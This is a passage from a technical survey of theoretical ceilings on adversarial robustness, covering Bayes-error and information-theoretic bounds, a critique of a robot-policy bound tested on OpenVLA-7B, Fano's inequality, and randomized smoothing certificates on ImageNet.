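It is hard to judge how much this matters for photographs. Yang and colleagues argue that very close pairs with different labels must be rare, because they found none between the test and training sets. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between a test picture and a training picture of another class was 0.220. They conclude that high robust accuracy on these test sets should be possible. That follows for the pictures in the test sets, but the measurement is weaker evidence about photographs in general. A few tens of thousands of pictures cover so little of a 3,072-dimensional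 space that the collection will lack close neighbours for almost any picture, whatever their class. Measuring the distance between pictures of the same class would be a useful control. If those are just as far apart, the lack of close pairs with different labels is little evidence about whether the classes overlap.

### A ceiling from the overlap between classes

Zhang and Sun try to account for the missing pictures by estimating the distribution they come from. They start from the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can have on unaltered inputs:

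Bayes error = average over inputs x of (1 − the probability of the most likely label at x)

The Bayes error is above zero whenever the same input can have more than one correct label. Zhang and Sun give the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could also show a dog from behind. They acknowledge the argument that real data sets are well separated, but reply that taking and compressing a photograph always loses information. They also point out that when people relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, they disagreed on more than a third of them. That figure probably overstates the problem, since it includes pictures on which almost everyone agreed. Zhang and Sun estimate the Bayes error for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 at between 3.1% and 5.2%.

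If an attacker picks a change at random from those the budget allows, instead of searching for the worst one, the resulting noise blurs the distribution of each class. This blurring can raise the Bayes error but cannot lower it. On Moons, an artificial dataset with two features and two crescent-shaped classes, the Bayes error rose from 8.54% to 9.24% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15. On Chan, another two-feature dataset, it rose from 5.39% to 9.66%.

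This part of the derivation is sound. An attacker can always choose a change at random, so the worst change does at least as much damage as a random one. No classifier's robust error can therefore be below the Bayes error of the blurred data. For Moons at that budget, this gives a ceiling of about 90.8%. But the ceiling is weak, because random noise usually does much less damage than a deliberate attack, especially when inputs have thousands of values.

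#### The claim about uncertain inputs

To get a lower ceiling, Zhang and Sun make the stronger claim that no classifier can be robust at an input whose label is uncertain. They reason that if an input can be either a cat or a dog, any answer is wrong for one of them. The lowest possible robust error would then be at least the probability of drawing such an input.

This claim overcounts errors. If 99% of the inputs at some point are cats and 1% are dogs, a classifier that answers "cat" there is right 99% of the time, but all the inputs there count as errors under this claim. With the two bell curves, every point on the line could come from either class, so the ceiling would be 0%. The exact ceiling at a budget of 1 is 84.1%.

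The claim holds only under a stricter definition of robustness, which requires the classifier to be right about every input that could occur nearby, whatever label that input might have. When Zhang and Sun applied that definition to their classifier for Moons, its certified accuracy fell from 84.24% to almost zero. They concede that certified accuracy in the usual sense can exceed this ceiling, and they derive another formula for it.

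That formula gives their best-known figure, a ceiling of 67.49% for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, rather than the more common 8/255. The calculation finds the boundaries in the blurred data where the most likely label changes. It counts every input within ε of a boundary as an error. For the remaining inputs, it adds the chance that the most likely label is wrong.

The bell curves can be used to test this formula too, because their true ceiling is known. At a budget of 1, the formula gives a minimum error of 19.5%. But a classifier with its boundary at the midpoint has a robust error of only 15.9%, so its robust accuracy of 84.1% exceeds the supposed ceiling of 80.5%. The formula accounts for the attacker twice, once by blurring the data and again by discarding everything near the boundary. It also considers only one set of boundaries, but a true ceiling has to hold for every classifier,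 and one with different boundaries might do better. The real ceiling for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 might still be near 67.49%, but this derivation doesn't prove it.

#### Estimating a distribution in 3,072 dimensions

Even a correct formula would need the distribution of CIFAR-10 pictures, which nobody knows. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each known picture and treats the sum of the bumps for a class as that class's distribution. The overlap between classes depends on how wide the bumps are. The closest CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels differ by 54 brightness steps in at least one colour value, so with narrow enough bumps the classes hardly overlap and the ceiling is close to 100%, while very wide bumps make the classes almost indistinguishable.

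More data would reduce this dependence, but very slowly. For smooth distributions, halving the mean squared error of such an estimate takes about 2^((d + 4)/4) times as many samples, where d is the number of dimensions. A dataset with two features, like Chan, would need fewer than three times as many, while CIFAR-10 would need 2^769 times as many. Real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pictures, so the true requirement should be less extreme. But CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training pictures per class, so its estimate deserves far less trust than the one for Chan.

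Matching gives a ceiling of 100% for the same photographs. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, two pictures conflict only if no colour value differs by more than four brightness steps, and no two CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels are close to being that similar. The difference between 100% and 67.49% comes from assumptions about pictures that nobody has collected. The 100% figure is exact for the training set but optimistic for photographs in general. The 67.49% figure is an estimate for photographs in general and could be too high or too low.

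### Ceilings from high-dimensional geometry

Other ceilings rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of many high-dimensional distributions to place most of their probability close to any boundary that divides them into sizeable parts. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) applies this to pictures from a generative model, a program that turns a list of d random numbers into a picture. It assumes that the random numbers follow independent bell curves and that the program is smooth, so that moving the numbers by a distance t changes the picture by at most L × t. If no class covers more than half of the pictures, then for any classifier, a change of size 2L or less is enough to alter the predicted label of more than 80% of pictures. On the same scale, a typical picture has a size of at least √(d − 1). With L = 1 and 10,001 random numbers, a change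 of size 2 is enough for pictures of size 100. Dohmatob points out that many other concentration results apply only to classifiers that already make mistakes on unaltered inputs. The theorem about generative models has no such condition, but it applies to real photographs only if a smooth program with many random inputs describes them. Fawzi and colleagues recognize that this is doubtful. Their theorem covers every classifier, including human vision, so if small changes don't fool people, natural photographs can't come from such a program.

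## The case for measuring the information that survives a perturbation

The exact ceilings in the previous section depend on whether an attacker can turn pictures of different classes into the same picture. One can also measure how much information an altered picture retains about the original or its label, since no classifier can recover what the perturbation has erased. Tai applies this idea to robots, proposing that researchers report how far a model falls short of an information limit calculated at the perturbation budget the robot will face in use.

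### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain we are about a random quantity before we see it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

The sum runs over the values x that X can take, and p(x) is the probability of each. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and a label with ten equally likely values has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

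Mutual information is the amount by which seeing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once we know Y. Mutual information is zero if X and Y are independent, and it equals H(X) if Y determines X.

Suppose X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a faulty line flips its sign 10% of the time. Someone who sees the output Y still has 0.325 nats of uncertainty about X, so X and Y share 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. If Y then passes through a second line with the same fault, the final output has the wrong sign 18% of the time and shares only 0.222 nats with X.

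The data processing inequality generalises this example. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). A classifier receives only the altered picture, so its answer can't contain more information about the original than the altered picture does.

### A bound for robot policies

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and a written instruction and returns a robot action. Let X be the observation, A* the correct action (taken from an expert's demonstration) and A the model's action. An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the observation, which gives X̃ = X + δ, and the model responds with the action Ã. Tai defines two quantities:

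capability = I(A*; A)

robustness = I(A; Ã) − I(A; δ)

Capability is high if you can infer the correct action from the model's action. Robustness is high if you can infer from the model's action under attack what it would have done without the attack. The subtracted term is meant to penalise models that pass the perturbation through to their actions.

His theorem applies to any model with a finite set of actions:

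capability + robustness ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X̃)

The proof has three steps:

1. Capability equals H(A*) − H(A* | A). The remaining uncertainty H(A* | A) can't be negative, so capability is at most H(A*).
2. The model computes A from X and Ã from X̃. Applying the data processing inequality twice gives I(A; Ã) ≤ I(A; X̃) ≤ I(X; X̃).
3. Mutual information is never negative, so subtracting I(A; δ) can't raise robustness above I(X; X̃).

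Adding the two limits gives the theorem.

Much of the detail in an image has no bearing on what the robot should do, so I(X; X̃) can be far larger than anything the model could use. Tai therefore derives a tighter version for models that begin with an encoder φ, a network that reduces the image to a shorter list of numbers. If the rest of the model sees only that list, step 2 also works with φ(X) and φ(X̃):

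capability + robustness ≤ H(A*) + I(φ(X); φ(X̃))

This bound is never higher than the first, but it applies only to models that share the encoder.

### What the tests on OpenVLA-7B found

Tai tested OpenVLA-7B, an openly available robot model, on LIBERO, a benchmark with four suites of simulated manipulation tasks. He attacked the images by following the model's gradient for ten steps, using 200 images for each combination of suite, budget and random seed. The table gives averages over the suites, except in the last two columns, which cover only the Spatial suite. All figures except the budgets and task successes are in nats.

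| ℓ∞ budget | Bound | Capability | Robustness | Encoder term, Spatial | Tasks completed under attack, Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5,996 | 6.53 | 1.24 | 188.5 | 5 of 6 |
| 4/255 | 4,959 | 6.53 | 1.31 | 134.3 | 4 of 6 |
| 8/255 | 3,927 | 6.53 | 1.29 | 87.1 | 2 of 6 |
| 16/255 | 2,914 | 6.53 | 1.30 | 58.3 | 0 of 6 |

Capability is constant because Tai computes it on unaltered images. Measured robustness also hardly changes, even though the robot goes from completing five of six tasks to completing none. On the Spatial suite alone, measured robustness rises slightly, from 1.26 to 1.46 nats. Six attempts per budget is a small sample, but Tai also cites earlier work in which an attack at 16/255 cut the model's success rate on LIBERO from 95% to under 5%.

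The mutual information estimate may be part of the explanation. Tai sorted the actions into a 16-by-16 grid for each action dimension, so 200 samples were spread over 256 cells. Another estimator gave negative values, which are impossible for mutual information. After repeating one test with 2,000 samples, he concluded that the true value was near zero.

The definition is also a problem, because mutual information doesn't measure whether an action is right. If an attack made a robot move left whenever it should move right, and vice versa, its actions would still reveal exactly what it would have done without the attack.

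Tai recommends reporting slack at the perturbation budget the robot faces in deployment, which has to be found separately. Slack is the bound minus both capability and robustness. He argues that two models with a robustness of 2.0 nats are not equivalent if one is 0.1 nats below its limit and the other is 3.0 nats below. He expects I(X; X̃) to shrink and the limit to tighten as the budget grows, so slack measured at a small, harmless budget would overstate the room for improvement in deployment.

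### Two separate limits don't make a trade-off

Tai's proof shows that capability is at most H(A*) and robustness is at most I(X; X̃), but nothing in it makes one fall when the other rises. The theorem therefore doesn't imply Tai's conclusion that any change to a model's architecture must trade capability against robustness within a fixed total.

In his example, capability and robustness both reach their upper limits. Suppose the correct action is to repeat the observation, the model does so, and the perturbation is independent of the observation. Capability is then H(A*) and robustness is I(X; X̃). For example, if the observation X is +1 or −1 with equal probability and a coin toss decides whether the perturbation is 2 or 0, capability is 0.693 nats and robustness is 0.347 nats.

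The definition of robustness has another problem when the attack depends on the input. Suppose X is +1 or −1, the attacker always moves X towards zero by 0.1, and the model returns the sign of the result. The model never makes a mistake, so A and Ã share 0.693 nats. But the perturbation is −0.1 when X is +1 and +0.1 when X is −1, so it also shares 0.693 nats with A. Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives this model a robustness of zero.

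The problem doesn't appear in the OpenVLA tests because Tai replaced δ in the subtracted term with a single number, its largest absolute value. When an attack uses its whole budget, that number is nearly the same for every image, so it contains almost no information about the action.

Accuracy and robustness can really conflict, as the earlier example with 400 weak features showed, but the conflict has to come from the data and the permitted changes. Wang, Aeron and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Machine Learning via Privacy/Rate-Distortion Theory*, computed such a conflict for a small artificial problem with five inputs and five labels. They found the decision rule with the lowest worst-case loss for each of a range of budgets. The rules designed for larger budgets had higher losses on unaltered data. At the largest budgets, the best rule ignored the input and guessed from the class frequencies.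 Its loss was about 1.6 nats, whereas a rule designed for unaltered data could reach 0.34.

### Whether information must shrink as the budget grows

Tai's advice on slack assumes that I(X; X̃) falls as the budget increases. This is true of independent Gaussian noise with growing variance. Adding more noise to a slightly noisy picture produces a very noisy one, which by the data processing inequality can't contain more information about the original than the slightly noisy picture did.

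The argument fails when the perturbation depends on the input, as an attacker's does. With X = ±1 again, we can compare three perturbations: random noise spread evenly between −ε and ε, an attack that always moves X by the full ε towards the other value, and the allowed change that leaves the least information.

| Budget ε | Random noise | Full move towards the other value | Least information any allowed change leaves |
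|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0 |

If an input is either +1 or −1, an attacker with a budget below 1 cannot destroy any information, because the perturbed value keeps its sign. With a budget of exactly 1, the attacker can move both values to zero and erase all the information. With a budget of 2, the attacker can turn +1 into −1 and −1 into +1. A classifier that reads the sign is then always wrong, but all the information survives because the perturbed value still determines the original.

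Unlike the information left by the full move, the minimum over all permitted changes (last column) cannot rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning* (Yi, Mudumbai and Xu, 2020) defines an optimal attack by this minimum, as the permitted change that leaves the least information about the quantity of interest.

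#### The link to data compression

The same minimum is central to the theory of compression, where it is called the rate-distortion function:

R(D) = the smallest I(X; X̃) for which the average distortion is at most D

An attacker who wants to erase information has the same problem as a compressor, which is to discard as much information as possible while keeping the output close to the original. The rate-distortion function gives the least information that can remain when the allowed distortion is D. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) states that this function is continuous, never rises as D grows, and is convex, so it never falls faster as D grows.

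Those last two properties depend on limiting the average distortion. A perturbation budget limits the change to every input, and in the ±1 example the minimum information then drops abruptly from 0.69 nats to 0 at a budget of 1. If only the average change had to stay within 0.5, an attacker could flip a quarter of the inputs, changing each by 2, which would leave 0.13 nats, compared with 0.69 under a strict limit of 0.5. Smooth rate-distortion curves are therefore a poor guide to how much information survives under an ℓ∞ budget.

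*Learning Scalable ℓ∞-constrained Near-lossless Image Compression* (2021) describes a compression method that keeps every colour value within a chosen number of steps of the original. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 could do a crude version of this by rounding each colour value to the middle of a block of 17 values, which moves it by at most eight steps and leaves 16 possible values instead of 256. A CIFAR-10 picture can contain at most 3,072 × ln 256, or about 17,000 nats, before rounding and about 8,500 afterwards. Specifying the label takes only 2.3 nats, so the amount of information left in the whole picture is a poor measure of whether the label survives.

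In communication, the minimum is the threshold rate for sending data past an attacker. *Coding into a source*, by Agarwal, Sahai and Mitter, proves that a sender can do this reliably against any attacker limited to distortion D at any rate below R(D), but in general not above it. The sender needs long messages and must share random numbers with the receiver. The attacker's distortion must also stay within D on almost every long stretch. If only the average were limited, the attacker could toss a coin once and, on tails, replace every message with zeros. A photograph is a single input that nobody has encoded against attack, so the theorem doesn't directly give a limit for classifiers.

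Yi and colleagues also found that, when the attacker has a fixed total budget, more information survives if the input contains several copies of a signal instead of one. With a signal variance of 1 and a total squared budget of 1, an attacker can erase a single copy completely but must leave 0.69 nats if there are four. This protection disappears under an ℓ∞ budget, because the attacker may change every value by the full ε no matter how many copies there are.

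### The formula behind the reported bounds

Nobody can measure I(X; X̃) directly for images with 49,152 colour values. Tai used a formula for Gaussian channels instead:

I(X; X̃) ≤ Σ ½ ln(1 + λᵢ/σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the perturbation, and λᵢ is the variance of the images along the i-th independent direction. Tai says the formula is an upper bound even if the attacker adapts to the input.

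The formula gives an upper bound on the surviving information if the perturbation is Gaussian noise that doesn't depend on the image. For other perturbations, it can be too low. *Comparison of Channels* (2016) states that if the signal is Gaussian, Gaussian noise leaves less information than any other uncorrelated noise of the same power. For such noise, the formula is therefore a lower bound. *Worst-Case Additive Noise in Wireless Networks* (2012) also describes Gaussian noise as the worst case, but for noise that is independent of the signal.

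A deliberate perturbation can preserve all the information in an input. For example, if a colour value is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 255, an attack can swap 0–7 with 8–15, 16–23 with 24–31, and so on. Every value moves by eight, but the swap can be undone, so all ln 256 = 5.55 nats survive. The value has a variance of about 5,461 and the change has a variance of 64, so the formula ½ ln(1 + 5,461/64) gives only 2.23 nats.

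If the budget limits the average squared change, the formula gives an upper limit on the information that survives the most damaging attack. For a Gaussian signal with variance λ and an average squared change of D, Yi and colleagues' result puts the minimum surviving information at ½ ln(λ/D) as long as D is no more than λ. This minimum reaches zero at D = λ, where independent noise of the same power would still leave 0.35 nats, so the formula is above the minimum.

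But Tai's attacker can change each value only up to a fixed limit. In the ±1 example with a limit of ε = 0.9, every allowed change leaves at least 0.69 nats, yet the formula gives 0.40 when σ² is set to ε², as in Tai's synthetic tests. The formula therefore gives an estimate for an ℓ∞ attack, not a proven bound.

The number of sampled images can also affect the result. Tai estimated the variances from 1,500 video frames per suite, which can capture at most 1,499 of the 49,152 directions. The remaining directions add nothing to the sum, so a larger sample could raise the result. The encoder version uses 200 images, so it can capture at most 199 of 2,176 directions.

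This also explains why the reported bound falls by nearly the same amount each time ε doubles. Doubling ε quadruples σ², which lowers the term for each direction by about ln 2 if the images vary much more than the perturbation in that direction. Over 1,499 directions, the total is 1,039 nats per doubling, close to the drops of 1,037, 1,032 and 1,013 in the table. The decline comes almost entirely from putting a larger ε into the formula, so it isn't evidence about how much information the attacks destroyed.

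### Why slack is a poor measure of progress

Because capability and robustness barely change, slack falls with the bound, from 5,988 nats at a perturbation size of 2/255 to 2,906 at 16/255. Tai suggests that slack near zero identifies models with the best possible combination of capability and robustness. But in his tests, slack fell by half while the robot's success rate on the Spatial suite dropped to zero.

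Slack can also put defences in the wrong order. Tai computed encoder slack for several of them, including these on the Spatial suite at 2/255:

| Version of OpenVLA-7B | Measured robustness (nats) | Encoder slack (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.26 | 206.5 |
| JPEG compression of each input | 1.36 | 295.5 |
| Extra training on attacked images | 0.20 | 195.8 |

The version with extra training has the smallest slack of these and by far the lowest measured robustness. JPEG compression raises robustness slightly, but it also shrinks the perturbation before it reaches the encoder, so the formula gives a higher limit. Tai himself warns that ranking defences by encoder slack alone is misleading. He recommends reporting robustness as well, but his robustness estimate did not reflect the robot's collapse under attack.

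He also reports that slack predicts success, with a correlation of −0.84 between encoder slack and success across eight conditions, four with unaltered images and four with attacks at 8/255. Slack for unaltered images is between 16 and 23 nats, much lower than under attack, but these values match the other published figures only if the encoder term is zero. For the Spatial suite, for example, 26.77 − 7.54 − 1.37 gives the listed 17.9. An unaltered image shares all its information with itself, so the encoder term should be largest there. Correcting this would make slack highest for the unaltered images, where the robot did best, and the correlation would be positive.

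Tai's other main evidence is that the inequality held in all 308 tests. No data can violate a proven inequality, so these tests could only have revealed errors in the estimates or the code. The 252 synthetic tests are useful for finding such errors because the exact answers are known. The OpenVLA tests are much weaker checks because capability and robustness together came to about 8 nats, while the bounds were in the thousands. The estimates could have been hundreds of times too low without producing an apparent violation.

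### From information to labelling errors

For a classifier, the relevant quantity is the information that the altered picture still contains about the label. Fano's inequality converts this information into a minimum error rate. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives the standard form for M equally likely labels:

error ≥ 1 − (I + ln 2) / ln M

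Here I is the mutual information between the true label and the prediction. By the data processing inequality, it is at most the information that the perturbed image carries about the label. A classifier's robust accuracy can't exceed its accuracy under any single permitted attack, so every such attack that removes enough information about the label gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

With ten labels, the right-hand side is positive only when I is below ln 10 − ln 2, or about 1.6 nats. Above that, the standard form sets no limit at all. A sharper version, which *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) states for equally likely labels, takes effect as soon as any of the label's 2.3 nats are missing:

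I ≥ ln M − h(e) − e ln(M − 1)

Here e is the error rate and h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The two sides are equal if the error rate is the same for every predicted label and all wrong labels are equally likely.

| Label information left (nats) | Highest accuracy, standard form | Highest accuracy, sharper form |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | no limit | 95.1% |
| 1.5 | 95.2% | 83.7% |
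| 1.0 | 73.5% | 68.9% |
| 0.5 | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| 0 | 30.1% | 10.0% |

When no information survives the perturbation, guessing on a ten-class problem is 10% accurate, and only the sharper form of the bound gives that figure. The values for OpenVLA are so large that neither form would limit accuracy on such a problem, even at 16/255, where 58.3 nats remain in the encoder term.

#### A Fano bound for trained networks

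In *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020) applied the standard form to the output scores of trained CIFAR-10 networks. They searched for the perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 that left the least information about the input in those scores. For the best network, 1.08 nats remained, which gives a ceiling of 77.0% on accuracy. The robustly trained networks reached about 50% accuracy under attack, and their ceilings were about 75%. For ordinary networks, accuracy and information were both close to zero, but the ceiling was still about 30%, the lowest the standard form can give for ten classes.

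The sharper form would lower the 77.0% to 71.5%. Both figures are ceilings only for classifiers that use this network's scores, not for CIFAR-10 as a whole, so the best model on *RobustBench*, with 73.71% accuracy under attack at the same budget, is consistent with both. The estimated ceilings could also be too high if the search missed a more damaging perturbation, or too low if the neural estimator underestimated the information.

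Fano's inequality can also be used to argue for a defence. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (2021) uses it to show that giving a classifier another source of information about the label raises the upper limit on its accuracy, although its actual accuracy may not rise.

#### An exact result for cross-entropy loss

Fano's inequality is only a one-sided limit on error rates, but for cross-entropy loss the relationship is exact. Wang and colleagues proved that the lowest average loss any classifier can achieve under attack is

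least loss = H(Y) − the smallest I(Y; X̃) an allowed perturbation can leave

where Y is the label. In the earlier example of six points on a line, the least loss at a budget of 1 was 0.32. The two classes are equally common, so H(Y) is 0.69, and the best attack leaves 0.37 nats of label information.

The attacker may have to act at random to minimize the label information that survives. Wang and colleagues give the example of three equally likely inputs, 0, 2 and 4, each with its own label, where the attacker can move each input by at most 1. The attacker moves 0 to 1 and 4 to 3. Always moving 2 to the same side leaves 0.64 nats of label information, while moving it to 1 or 3 with equal probability leaves 0.46 nats.

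This result lets us interpret ceilings computed from real images in terms of information. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) calculated the lowest loss any classifier could achieve under attack for pairs of classes, using 5,000 training images per class. The lowest loss was zero up to an ℓ2 budget of about 3.0 for the MNIST digits 3 and 7, and about 4.0 for CIFAR-10's cats and horses. Up to those budgets, no attack can remove any label information from these training images. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, about one eighth of the budget for cats and horses.

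At larger budgets, networks can come close to the lowest possible loss. For dresses and trainers in Fashion-MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 5.0, the lowest possible loss was 0.401, so 0.29 of the original 0.69 nats of label information survive. An adversarially trained network had a loss of 0.451 on the same pictures. Training it with the best possible classifier's probabilities as targets, with some adjustment, lowered its loss to 0.419. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the networks' loss and the lowest possible loss was far larger even at moderate budgets, so a lack of label information in the training pictures doesn't explain most of the networks' loss there.

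Like other upper limits computed from a finite sample, these are probably too high for photographs in general. In a test with artificial Gaussian data, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the difference between the limits for a sample and for the full distribution grows with the number of dimensions.

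## The case for better certificates in randomized smoothing

The ceilings computed from real photographs are well above what trained networks achieve, so better methods might certify more pictures at large budgets. Randomized smoothing is a natural candidate because it works with networks of any size. According to Cohen and colleagues, in 2019 it was the only certified defence that had been made to work on full-resolution ImageNet. All radii below are in ℓ2 unless the text names ℓ∞.

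### From votes to a radius

The method starts with an ordinary network, the base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value and returns the label that the base classifier gives most often. Nobody can compute the exact chance of each label for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the picture and note the most common label, say "cat".
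2. Classify N fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for "cat".
3. Use the count to compute a lower limit p on the chance of "cat", with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above 1/2, certify "cat" within the radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that has a share p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. It is 0 for p = 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%.

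Suppose σ is 1 and 99,000 of 100,000 copies come out as "cat". The lower limit is then 98.90%, Φ⁻¹ of that is 2.29, and the certified radius is 2.29. Other counts give these radii:

| Votes for "cat" out of 100,000 | Lower limit p | Certified radius at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 59.52% | 0.24 |
| 90,000 | 89.70% | 1.26 |
| 99,000 | 98.90% | 2.29 |
| 99,900 | 99.87% | 3.00 |
| 100,000 | 99.99% | 3.81 |

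The certificate describes an ideal vote over all possible noise. A working system votes over perhaps 100 noisy copies of the input and abstains when the result is close. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can therefore make the system abstain often, but can only rarely make it return a wrong label.

### Why Gaussian noise guarantees a radius

The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and an attack δ moves the whole cloud by δ. We know only that the base classifier labels a share p of the original cloud "cat". To get a guarantee, we have to assume the worst base classifier that fits this fact.

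That classifier would make its mistakes at points that are rare in the original cloud but common in the shifted one. With Gaussian noise, the ratio of the shifted density to the original depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the attack, and it rises steadily with that distance. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, with the label "cat" on the near side and some other label on the far side.

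For a share p of the original cloud to lie on the near side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the picture. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards it by ‖δ‖, so the chance of "cat" becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ(t) is the share of the bell curve to the left of t. This stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius. Any other base classifier with the same p does at least as well.

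A proof that uses only p can't certify a radius larger than R, because the classifier with the flat boundary changes its answer just beyond R. The earlier two-input classifier has such a boundary, 0.2 from the input. With σ = 0.5, the chance of "cat" is Φ(0.4), or 65.5%, and the formula gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, the exact distance. A neural network's boundaries bend, so its smoothed version may be robust well beyond R.

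### The sampling cap

Even if every copy agrees, the sample can't show that p is 1. The best lower limit from N copies is 0.001^(1/N), which for 100,000 copies is 99.993% and gives a radius of 3.81σ. A base classifier that answers "cat" to every input is robust at any distance, but it would get the same certificate.

Certifying larger radii takes many more copies. The times below assume 110 seconds per 100,000 copies, the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet in 2019.

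| Radius | Copies needed if all agree | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 5,100 | 6 seconds |
| 4σ | 218,000 | 4 minutes |
| 5σ | 24 million | 7 hours |
| 6σ | 7 billion | 89 days |

Faster hardware shortens all these times, but certifying a radius of 6σ still takes about 290 times as long as certifying 5σ. In practice, more computation raises the cap by about one σ.

Many recent ImageNet results use only 10,000 noisy copies of each picture, which lowers the cap on the certified radius to 3.2σ. At σ = 1, a picture can then be certified at a radius of 3.0 only if at most three copies get a label other than the majority label. With 100,000 copies, the limit is about 100.

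#### Predicting the vote instead of taking it

Sampling is also slow at ordinary radii. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives the usual number of network evaluations as 10,000 to 100,000 per input. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) replace up to 10,000 of these evaluations with one. They train a second network, the surrogate, to predict from the clean picture how the votes would split. They then compare its predictions with real votes on a calibration set and choose a correction c that covers most of its overestimates. If the surrogate predicts "cat" with probability q, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − c).

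The surrogate's certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of sampling's, and after about 100,000 queries it has saved as much computation as its training used. But it doesn't help at large radii, because subtracting a correction of 0.01 from its predicted probability would cap the radius at 2.33σ even if that probability were 1.

The guarantee is also narrower than the usual one. It assumes that inputs come from the same source as the calibration set, which isn't true of a picture an attacker has already altered. And it covers only the smoothed classifier's label within the radius, while the deployed system returns the surrogate's label. The two labels agree at the original picture with high probability, but the surrogate may label a nearby altered picture differently. To be sure of returning the certified label there, the system would have to take the vote.

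### More noise hides the picture

Doubling σ doubles the cap, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise. At σ = 1, the noise's standard deviation equals the full range from black to white.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, addressed this by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The certificate remains valid because the two networks together count as one base classifier. Even so, accuracy on unattacked ImageNet images fell from 82.8% at σ = 0.25 to 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0.

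Three later methods try to get more out of equally noisy pictures:

- *DensePure* (2022) cleans each noisy copy in several steps, repeats this several times and takes a majority vote over the results.
- Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train one network to represent a picture in the same way at neighbouring noise levels, so that it needs no separate denoiser.
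- Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, look for noise that the denoiser misjudges badly enough to mislead the classifier, and train the classifier on the resulting pictures.

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet as a percentage. The third column has the best results that Carlini and colleagues found for methods that don't use a diffusion model.

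| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Best without diffusion, 2022 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | *DensePure*, 2022 | Lei and colleagues, 2025 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 57.0 | 71.1 | 77.8 | 64.0 | 74 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 44.6 | 54.3 | 67.0 | 51.2 | 64 |
| 1.5 | 29 | 39.8 | 38.1 | 54.6 | 40.0 | 56 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 30.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 32.6 | 40 |
| 3.0 | 12 | 23.4 | 13.1 | 25.8 | – | 29 |

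Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.50 as the best noise level for a radius of 2.0. That must be a misprint, since the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level is 1.91. For the same result, Carlini and colleagues quote an accuracy of 44% on unaltered images, which matches σ = 1.00.

At a radius of 3.0, certified accuracy has more than doubled since 2019, but methods without diffusion models account for about two thirds of that gain. The first diffusion denoiser was 14 points better than earlier methods at a radius of 0.5 but 10 points worse at 3.0. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the denoiser adds false content when the noise is heavy, so the denoised image may belong to a different class.

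Some of the accuracy loss at high noise comes from the denoiser rather than from information lost to the noise. In a CIFAR-10 test at σ = 1, Carlini and colleagues replaced their one-step denoiser with an 18-step procedure, and one classifier's accuracy on the denoised images rose from 35.8% to 53.8%.

The recent figures at large radii are less certain than they look. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested 100 pictures, so their 29% is compatible with a true value from about 21% to 39%. The choice of classifier matters even more. *DensePure* certified 42.2% at a radius of 2.0 with a classifier that is right on 89% of unaltered pictures, but only 18.4% when Lei and colleagues ran it with one that is right on 81%. Their run took 52 minutes per picture with 10,000 copies. Lei and colleagues' own largest model takes under two minutes per picture with 100,000 copies, and it certifies 25.0% at a radius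 of 2.5.

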